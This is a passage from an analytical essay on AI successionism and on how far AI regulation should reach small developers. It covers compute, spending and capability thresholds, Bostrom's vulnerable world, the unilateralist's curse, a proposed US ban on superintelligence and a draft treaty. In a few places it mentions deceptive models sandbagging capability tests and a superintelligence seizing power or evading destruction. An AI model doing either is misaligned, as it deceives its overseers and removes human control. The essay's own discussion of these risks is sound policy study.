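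The condition that replacement require little sacrifice is another weak point. Many people want children and grandchildren, and want something of their culture to outlive them. If giving that up would be a great loss to them, the sacrifice is not small, and the Future Beneficence Principle does not require replacement. Shiller says that our attachment to our own species resembles other biases, such as those in favor of our own sex or race. But a loss can be real even when it depends on partiality, as it is for parents who lose a child.

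Other philosophers have defended milder conclusions. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by ensuring that human-like lives continue after we die. His argument doesn't require humans to disappear. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved from extinction. They would only consider a successor that could preserve and pass on that value if a severe threat, such as climate change or an incurable virus, brought humanity to the brink of extinction.

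### Why the idea might spread even if it is false

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, believes successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why people would adopt it. He argues that it appeals to people because it relieves a painful conflict.

Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will surpass human achievements, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technological progress usually makes life better. Holding all these thoughts at once is uncomfortable. The story that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes much of the discomfort, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress.

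Kulveit compares culture to a search process. People combine existing ideas, and most combinations fail to spread, but those that relieve a widespread tension catch on. The ideas he lists include low opinions of humanity, high opinions of AI's moral status, and claims that history is heading in one direction. The arguments above contain examples, such as Shiller's description of human failings and Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable. Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread such ideas themselves. Without moderation, chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with users are more likely to persist, though AI companies' commercial interests work against this.

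But explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it, since people can adopt a true belief because it comforts them. One could explain the fear of AI catastrophe in a similar way, since it may appeal to people by making them feel they know something secret and important. Kulveit's description also does not fit everyone who holds successionist views. Some have never worked in AI and have no guilt to ease, and others may never have taken the risks seriously enough to feel conflicted.

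Kulveit replies that he does not find the arguments convincing enough to explain the idea's success. He says that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind. Shiller is a near exception, though his version is conditional and rules out force.

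Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among the people closest to AGI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. Researchers could check whether successionist views are more common among those people, but a positive result would be ambiguous, because they have also spent more time thinking about the subject. His account does weaken any appeal to popularity. If an idea would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, its success with them is poor evidence for it. But anyone who wants to reject Shiller's conclusion still has to say which of his assumptions is wrong.

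## The case for concentrating oversight on the largest developers

A person can reject machine succession and still think that special AI rules should bind only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Such rules might require a company to report its plans, test its models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. Everyone else, including most small AGI projects, would be subject only to ordinary law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

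### Why start with the biggest companies

So far, developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and this tends to make them riskier, because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them in more important settings.

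None of these links is exact. A model's loss can fall smoothly while its ability at some task jumps, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

But even a crude proxy can distinguish a hobbyist from a large laboratory. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 AI chip can perform 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. It would need about a thousand years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations and ten thousand to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the thresholds regulators were using in 2024. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough newer chips would cost about $7 million to reach the lower threshold and $70 million to reach the higher one, excluding salaries and experiments. Runs of this size also require a lot of scarce hardware and energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out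 that regulators can track those resources to find out which companies are scaling up.

Cost is another reason to spare small firms. A safety report might take two people six months to write whether their employer has five staff or five thousand. This argument may weaken. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. If they are right, a small firm could soon afford the paperwork, though it might still struggle to pay for secure premises or outside testers.

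Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even if governments had unlimited money, people with the time and technical competence to oversee frontier AI would remain scarce. An official who visits a three-person start-up cannot spend that time inspecting a company with thousands of times its computing power. Regulators would also have to find the small projects, which the GCRI researchers struggled to do.

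Finally, small entrants can keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. If rules drive them out, the remaining founders' opinions about humanity's future will matter more, and customers and employees who dislike those opinions will have fewer alternatives. This is a good argument against monopoly, but competition offers less protection against an irreversible accident, because more independent developers means more chances that one of them is reckless.

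### A line drawn by training compute

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which protective measures it needed. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop its precautions. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer also can't easily cut compute to escape the rules without weakening its model.

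This threshold exempts hobbyists, most academic groups and start-ups that adapt other companies' models. Among the newer companies, it could cover Safe Superintelligence but exempt Oak Lab.

Heim and Koessler accept such exemptions to avoid burdening start-ups and researchers whose models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. They acknowledge that some low-compute models could be dangerous. But they argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, and that tort law (under which people can sue for damages) and criminal law should apply to everyone. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

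OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 tested that expectation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and it released a much smaller version, o1-mini, at the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Part of the improvement came from compute that the models used while answering questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. This is strong evidence against relying on training compute alone, but much weaker evidence for watching small developers, because one of the largest AI companies built o1-mini.

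Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to continual learning. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large training run before any fine-tuning, but a continually learning agent may never have one. Regulators could instead count all the compute the agent uses over its working life, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would make the threshold too broad to distinguish capable systems from ordinary ones. Heim and Koessler cite Sutton's 2019 work among their sources for the hypothesis that scaling will keep working, although Oak Lab is now pursuing a cheaper method.

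Regulators would also need to change the threshold regularly, and it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have to supervise more start-ups and academics. They could instead raise it to spare those groups and accept more risk.

### A line drawn by spending

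Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to do so in the current one. A covered company's duties could then extend to all its frontier AI work. Regulators could ask how it protects valuable algorithms from spies, screens for employees who might sabotage its safety systems, and uses powerful models internally before releasing them. Rules that apply only to a model's properties would miss most of these practices.

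Proponents of regulating AI companies that spend above a set limit compare the approach to financial regulation. A bank's duties often depend on its size because its products change quickly and one bad process can make a safe product risky overnight. The leading AI companies' spending also changes more slowly than their technology, so legislators would have to revise a spending limit less often than one based on the technology. If a company split itself up to keep each part below the limit, courts could treat the parts as one, as they already do in other areas of law.

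A spending threshold of a billion dollars a year would exempt Oak Lab and nearly every project in the 2020 inventory. Even Safe Superintelligence could spend everything it has raised over four years, at $750 million a year, without being covered. The sample law also defines the relevant research as training models on "extensive, diverse datasets", and a company whose agents learn from their own experience might argue that this definition excludes its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, so a legislator could fix that.

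Ball and Ramakrishnan accept these gaps because they think the main task for now is to learn about new risks where those risks are likely to appear first. They acknowledge that rules based on a developer's spending would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. On how to regulate everyone else, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of smaller firms built such systems, governments could write a second set of rules for them. If anyone could build one, governments might restrict who may possess powerful models, but they see serious risks to personal liberty in that and doubt it would work without close international coordination.

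LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers compute thresholds to developer-level ones for now, provided regulators combine them with other measures. It argues that compute is clear and verifiable, and correlates with the risk the law is meant to address. The two approaches can be combined. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover everything done by any company that has trained at least one very large model. This would cover a well-funded start-up before its spending reached a billion dollars, but a small group with an efficient method would still be exempt.

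### A line drawn by measured capability

A developer's system matters more than its budget, so the most natural approach would be to regulate any system with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Such a definition would cover a lab as small as Oak Lab if it succeeded in building AGI, but would exempt an unsuccessful project, however ambitious, because its system could not cause the harm the law was written to prevent.

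Rules that depend on what a system can do require somebody to test it. Heim and Koessler point out that failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent, and that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the result. A developer can choose easy tests, and a deceptive model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The rules also could not apply at the start of training, because there would be no model to test yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. That incentive would be strongest for a small group whose work no outsider is watching.

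Legislators must also decide whether to measure ability against a fixed standard or against the best current models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as training gets cheaper, a fixed standard would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens. A relative standard would keep the number manageable, but it could exempt a dangerous model because better models existed.

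Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to test for capabilities, which leaves small projects unexamined. Ball and Ramakrishnan go slightly further in a note to their paper, where they say it might be reasonable, with caution, to impose some duties on any developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities or tendencies. This exception deserves fuller discussion, because it would apply to a successful small project without burdening all the unsuccessful ones.

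### The start-up lobby's case

Start-ups and their investors make a separate argument for exemptions, and they have money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) profits when the start-ups it backs do well. Writing for the firm in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that steep compliance costs would divert start-ups' resources from building products and leave customers with fewer choices in a more concentrated market. In its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan, a16z says that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, so reporting requirements threaten their ability to compete.

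The claim about lawyers is plausible, and an argument isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. But the proposal to set thresholds by revenue does more for investors than for safety. A company can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything, and a nonprofit or a wealthy founder's private project may never sell anything. A revenue threshold would exempt such developers while they did their riskiest research.

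The firm's wider position would free large developers from rules on development as well. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from a16z, argues that new laws should target harm to consumers, because rules on development burden innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives people, arise during training, and that the people who later use the model have little ability to detect them. They also doubt that rules on use would be lighter. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk assessments for AI decisions that affect access to jobs. On their reading, an employer might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

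Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, represents companies with a somewhat different interest. Its *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* explains that most start-ups build products on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies train. Rules on training would rarely apply to these start-ups directly, but they could lose access to models if developers became more cautious. Engine therefore urged New York's governor in August 2025 to veto the RAISE Act, a state bill on frontier models. It said the bill would discourage developers from offering models, especially open-source ones, by making them liable for what users do (Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025)). Engine's argument is about the supply of models and has little to do with the few start-ups trying to build AGI themselves.

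### Preparing for developers whom nobody oversees

Wherever legislators set the threshold for oversight, some developers will be exempt, others will be abroad, and a few will hide. Several researchers therefore argue that society should prepare for AI systems whose development it did not control.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can watch the frontier because developers need huge computing clusters to reach it. But once somebody reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Controls on a fixed ability would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

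She suggests using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the delay between an ability's first appearance and its spread to everyone else. During that time people know what is coming and can strengthen their defenses. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying their spread for a while.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan the defenses by tracing the chain of events from an AI's development and spread to its use, the first harm and the wider damage. Society can try to avoid dangerous use, defend against it when it happens, and remedy the damage afterwards.

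Suppose a small group publishes an open-weight model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Nobody can recall it, because people have already made copies. Hospitals, schools and power companies would be much better protected if experts had already staged test attacks on their systems with AI and helped fix the flaws. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend such tests, along with bug bounties, which pay people who find and report flaws. If an attack succeeded anyway, hospitals would need backup power and engineers would need to have practiced restarting the grid. If the model helped people design viruses instead, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could draw on stocks of protective equipment.

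These measures would work regardless of who released the model or why, and they would also help against attackers who used no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if a government relies mainly on keeping dangerous AI out of circulation, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat its plan. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and says it "must become central".

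Governments have neglected resilience partly because it is hard to organize. An official can restrict a company with one order, but resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies, hospitals and utilities to spend it well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for its competence at such tasks. Society's ability to adapt is a good reason to leave small developers alone only to the extent that society does adapt.

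Toner's plan also depends on a large company being the first to develop each new ability. If a small project discovered a better method and passed the frontier, it could release an ability nobody had seen before, and there would be no buffer. Toner herself worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### A developer who wants humans to lose control

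The main objection to a size threshold is that it doesn't account for what a developer is trying to do. A small project that wanted machines to take control from humans might need to succeed only once, yet it would have no more duties than a company of the same size that makes shopping assistants. Sutton is not such a developer, since he insists that change be voluntary, but another developer could agree with him about succession and care less about consent.

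Adaptation gives only a partial answer. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, where she is much less confident that adaptation would help. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but they examine a gradual case in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can supervise the results.

Some proposals would bar AI from certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for the most serious decisions, and let agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions. Careful trials would be worthwhile even for modest systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. These rules would hinder a successionist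 who hoped people would hand over power voluntarily, one job at a time, but would do little to stop a superintelligence that could take power without anyone's permission.

One argument against restricting developers is also weaker when the developer wants the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions need a stronger justification when they fall on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customer misuses its model. A developer who released an AI to displace humanity would be directly responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan's other concerns would still apply, including the danger of restricting people before there is clear evidence of harm.

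The best reply to the objection is that a wish for succession is dangerous only in someone who can act on it. A group that tried to reach superintelligence by known methods would have to buy so much compute that it would cross the same threshold as any other developer, whatever its members believed. If it hoped to find a method that needed less compute, a regulator would struggle to distinguish it from dozens of other projects with the same hope, nearly all of which will fail. Rules for all of them would burden the harmless ones, and the group that most wanted humans to lose control would be the most likely to ignore the rules or move abroad.

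This reply is convincing for projects that rely on scale. For a project with a cheap and powerful new method, it shows only that oversight would be difficult, not that it is unnecessary. A duty triggered by dangerous capabilities would narrow the gap without burdening every hobbyist. But someone would have to discover that the system was dangerous, and a developer who welcomed the loss of human control would have little reason to report it. Tort and criminal law would still apply, but they deter mainly through penalties after the fact, which mean little to someone who expects human institutions to be gone by then.

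## The case for rules that bind every developer

A size threshold would leave a small project free to develop a cheap route to superintelligence without telling anyone. Some people conclude that no developer is too small for oversight. They argue that even if small projects are unlikely to succeed, a single success could be irreversible, and nobody can tell in advance which exempt developer will succeed.

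### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives this worry its most general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution.

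Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to build. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to produce without a government's resources. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physics had instead allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Somebody would have done it, others would have followed, and cities could not have lasted.

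Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. People also have a very wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

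A very small residual would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million belonged to it, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Even if persuasion or psychiatric care won over half of them, which would be a remarkable achievement, 4,000 would remain. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the world would be hardly safer with 4,000 such people than with 8,000. Bostrom therefore looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance, which would have to work on nearly everyone.

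Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. That seems right, but it does not show that AGI is a black ball that any small group could use. So far, the most capable AI systems have needed enormous computing clusters, which makes them more like real nuclear weapons than like the easily made ones Bostrom imagines.

The paper also describes technologies with a hidden risk, which cause devastation by default even though nobody intends it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If they had wrongly concluded that it would not, their good intentions would not have prevented the disaster. A superintelligence that its developer wrongly believed to be under control would be a black ball of this type, and a rule against it would have to bind well-meaning,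 careful developers too.

A well-meaning developer could also inadvertently supply AGI to the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization if they could. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that any AGI whose parameters were published, leaked or stolen would soon lose its safeguards, because training can remove safeguards as well as add them. Users removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. A three-person company that wishes no harm might still be unable to keep a determined thief out of its computers. If its system were powerful enough, that weakness would be a reason to regulate the company's security whatever its size.

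### People who would end humanity on principle

Bostrom's argument depends on the apocalyptic residual existing, but he says fairly little about who is in it. Émile Torres has studied that question in work including the 2018 paper *Who would destroy the world?* Torres asks whether a given person or group would press a "doomsday button" if they had one. Most terrorists would not, because they want territory, a change of government or revenge on a particular enemy, and destroying the world would give them none of these.

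Torres finds several kinds of people who might press a doomsday button. Some religious groups believe that the world must be destroyed before a better one can begin. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Some radical environmentalists think the biosphere would be better off without humans. A strict negative utilitarian, who thinks that only the reduction of suffering matters, could reason that a painless end to all life would be the best possible outcome. Other people have a personal grudge against the whole species. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school gunmen, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind.

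Most successionists do not belong on this list. Sutton, Faggella and Verdon want intelligence to flourish and spread, so they would all have reason not to press a button that killed everyone and left no successor. A button that replaced every living person overnight with flourishing machines is a harder case. Shiller would refuse to press it because he rules out force. Sutton has said that change should be voluntary, and Faggella would at least want proof that the machines were worthy. De Garis comes closest to someone who might press it, but only in other people's summary of his position.

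Someone who only wants to destroy humanity could use a virus, but a successionist has to build a machine civilization that can survive without people, or an AI that will build one. This requires engineers, money and a long period in which ordinary institutions keep working, which gives other people a chance to notice the project.

However, successionists could still cause a catastrophe by mistake. Someone who thinks that machines will inherit the world anyway, and that this is fine, has less reason to delay a risky experiment than someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Torres's button does not measure this difference because it only tests what people would do on purpose. A person could also combine the two outlooks by despising humanity and thinking that any sufficiently clever machine would be an improvement. The successionists discussed so far have not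 expressed this view, but nobody has surveyed the founders of small projects about it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also cause a disaster when all its members mean well. In the 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider cases where any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates how good the action would be and takes it if the estimate is positive. All of them make errors, so the person most likely to act is the one whose error is most optimistic. As more people gain the power to act, the most optimistic error tends to get larger.

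Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would be bad, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer's estimate of that value is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. If five developers, each as careful and decent as the first, make separate estimates, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong and releases the system is about 58 percent.

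If each of *n* developers acts with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the probability that none of them acts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 2020 inventory included 53 projects with roughly 15 full-time people or fewer. If each had a 1 percent chance of taking a catastrophic step, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>53</sup>, or about 41 percent. Five large developers with a 10 percent chance each would give 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, which is also about 41 percent. A regulator who made the five large developers perfectly safe would still leave the 41 percent risk from the small projects.

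These values of *p* are invented, and the answer depends on them heavily:

| Chance that each project acts | At least one of 5 acts | At least one of 53 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A project can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to build a dangerous system and willing to run it, so *p* must account for both. A founder who would certainly release a superintelligence, but has a one in ten thousand chance of building one, belongs in the bottom row. At that probability, the 53 small projects together are much less dangerous than a single large company with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

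The formula also assumes that the projects decide independently, but they read the same papers and borrow each other's code. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody publishes a method for building superintelligence cheaply. If that happens, each project has a 10 percent chance of using the method disastrously; otherwise, they are all harmless. Each project's overall chance of causing a disaster is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one does so falls from 41 percent to about 10 percent. Nearly all the danger now comes from the method being published, so a regulator might do better to watch for that than to inspect all 53 projects.

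The arithmetic does not clearly support rules for every developer, either. In the 41 percent example, a regulator could remove as much risk by making five companies safe as by making 53 safe, with less than a tenth of the inspections. But the formula does show that an exemption is not justified just because each exempt developer is unlikely to act. The chance that at least one of them will act must also be low, and that depends on how many there are.

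### Why deference fails

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity," under which someone who could act alone should be less ready to do so and should give weight to what the others think. The group might discuss the decision first, vote, or follow a rule such as acting only if most members agree. This works because the members are all trying to estimate the same thing. If four other competent developers have looked at a system and decided not to release it, the fifth has good evidence that his own estimate of the value of releasing it is too high.

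But this remedy is of little use when the fifth developer has different aims. Suppose the other four refuse to release the system because it would probably displace humanity. The fifth agrees with their forecast but thinks displacing humanity is acceptable. He learns from their refusal only that they value human survival, which he already knew. Neither a discussion nor a lost vote would give him reason to think he has made a mistake by his own standards.

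Deference can still restrain a successionist on the factual parts of his plan. If he wants a conscious successor and the other four doubt that this system is conscious, he should take their doubt seriously, since a mistake would ruin his own project. If he is humble about ethics, he might also treat widespread moral disagreement as evidence that he is wrong. But a person who is confident of his values and satisfied with the machine will hold back only if he respects other people's right to decide, as Sutton says he does, or if somebody makes him.

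Voluntary caution, shared norms and professional consultation protect against developers who share the public's aims but have misjudged the facts. The best reason for making the rules binding is that a law can also restrain developers who do not share those aims. If the law applies to every developer, officials don't have to find out which founders favor succession, and this avoids most of the free-speech problems of regulating people for their opinions.

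### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping American proposal on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The sponsors define superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

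*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill three weeks earlier, set a lower threshold. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned AGI itself. The later definition covers only systems that surpass people, but a second ban in the bill covers much of what this definition leaves out.

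This second ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six of these traits and that any one is enough. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

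The bill would also pause development of "advanced" AI, but only for systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

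The bill's pause and charters would apply only above a minimum amount of training compute, which would exempt nearly all small developers. Its bans on superintelligence and on precursor traits have no such minimum. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, applies the ban to any "person or entity". A hobbyist would have no paperwork to file, but would commit a crime by building a banned system.

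Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built, although it is hard to see how officials would destroy a system that could outwit them.

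The bill's effect on Oak Lab would depend on how a court classified continual learning. The court might treat it as ordinary training, or it might decide that an agent that keeps learning modifies its own functions. Under the second reading, the lab's whole research program would be illegal long before it produced anything dangerous.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and that he thought some Republicans might support it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026)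 reports that British legislators have their own bill to ban superintelligent AI.

### A draft international agreement

A national ban does not bind developers in other countries. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the advance toward superintelligence until people know how to proceed safely, but existing AI applications could stay in use.

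The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and let inspectors monitor them. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a single A100 chip running at full speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a year, so this rule would apply to some very small projects.

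Governments would have to locate the chips to enforce the limits. The draft requires them to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a more recent AI chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen of them at full speed would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the declaration rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would be slow and expensive.

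A method that needed a thousandth of the compute could produce a dangerous system while staying below every limit. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work that would make AI training substantially more capable or efficient. This is the only proposal discussed here that directly targets projects like Oak Lab's, whose planned agent would use a small fraction of the power of one H100. It is also the most intrusive, because research is harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

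### Aguirre's limits on compute and rules on liability

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AGI while encouraging most other AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He sees the danger in the combination. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "Tool AI". A chatbot that waits for instructions, for example, is general but not very autonomous. He thinks Tool AI could supply most of the benefits people want.

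He proposes four measures. Developers would have to account for all the compute they use to train and run AI. Governments would set hard caps on the compute used for training and for running, so that no system could become too powerful or operate too fast for people to follow. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers of safer systems would get legal protection. Regulators would sort systems into tiers by risk and require guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could build the most dangerous ones.

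A continually learning agent might evade a cap on training compute, but a cap on the compute used to run it would still limit how fast it could think. Neither cap would do much about an agent that needed very little compute. For such an agent, Aguirre would have to rely on liability and the tiers, which depend on what a system is like rather than on how much compute its developer used.

Strict liability would encourage a small company, its insurers and its investors to be careful. But a start-up with a few million dollars cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs billions, and claims larger than the amount that would bankrupt it do not deter it further. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to have insurance before they start work. Insurance would not help after a takeover by a superintelligence, when there might be no courts to hear the claim, so protection against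 that risk has to come mostly from the prohibitions.

Aguirre also answers developers who say they can be trusted with AGI. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that other powers would have reason to fear AGI whether or not its owner could control it. An uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, and a controlled one would threaten its owner's rivals, some of whom have nuclear weapons. A small developer with excellent values could therefore start a dangerous confrontation just by getting close to AGI. This is a good reason not to exempt developers for their good character, though a much weaker one for projects that no government takes seriously.

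### Are the definitions too broad?

Legislators who want to stop a dangerous system before it exists have to ban something that comes earlier, and an earlier ban covers a larger number of harmless systems. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI. By the sponsors' own account, then, companies already have systems that the bill would outlaw.

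Small developers would have particular trouble with the word "possess". Someone who downloaded an open-weight model to write software might not know that it was also good at hacking. The trait of deceiving humans could apply even more widely, since poker programs bluff. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so a hobbyist who did not know what a model could do would have a defense. A founder who had spent years announcing that his system would surpass humanity would have more trouble using that defense.

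Supporters reply that some vagueness is unavoidable. A petition on the advocacy site Resistbot, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits Yampolskiy with the observation that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation. Drug regulators, for instance, do not need a perfect definition of safety to keep a poison off the market. The petition adds that it may be too late to act once a system has proved to be superintelligent.

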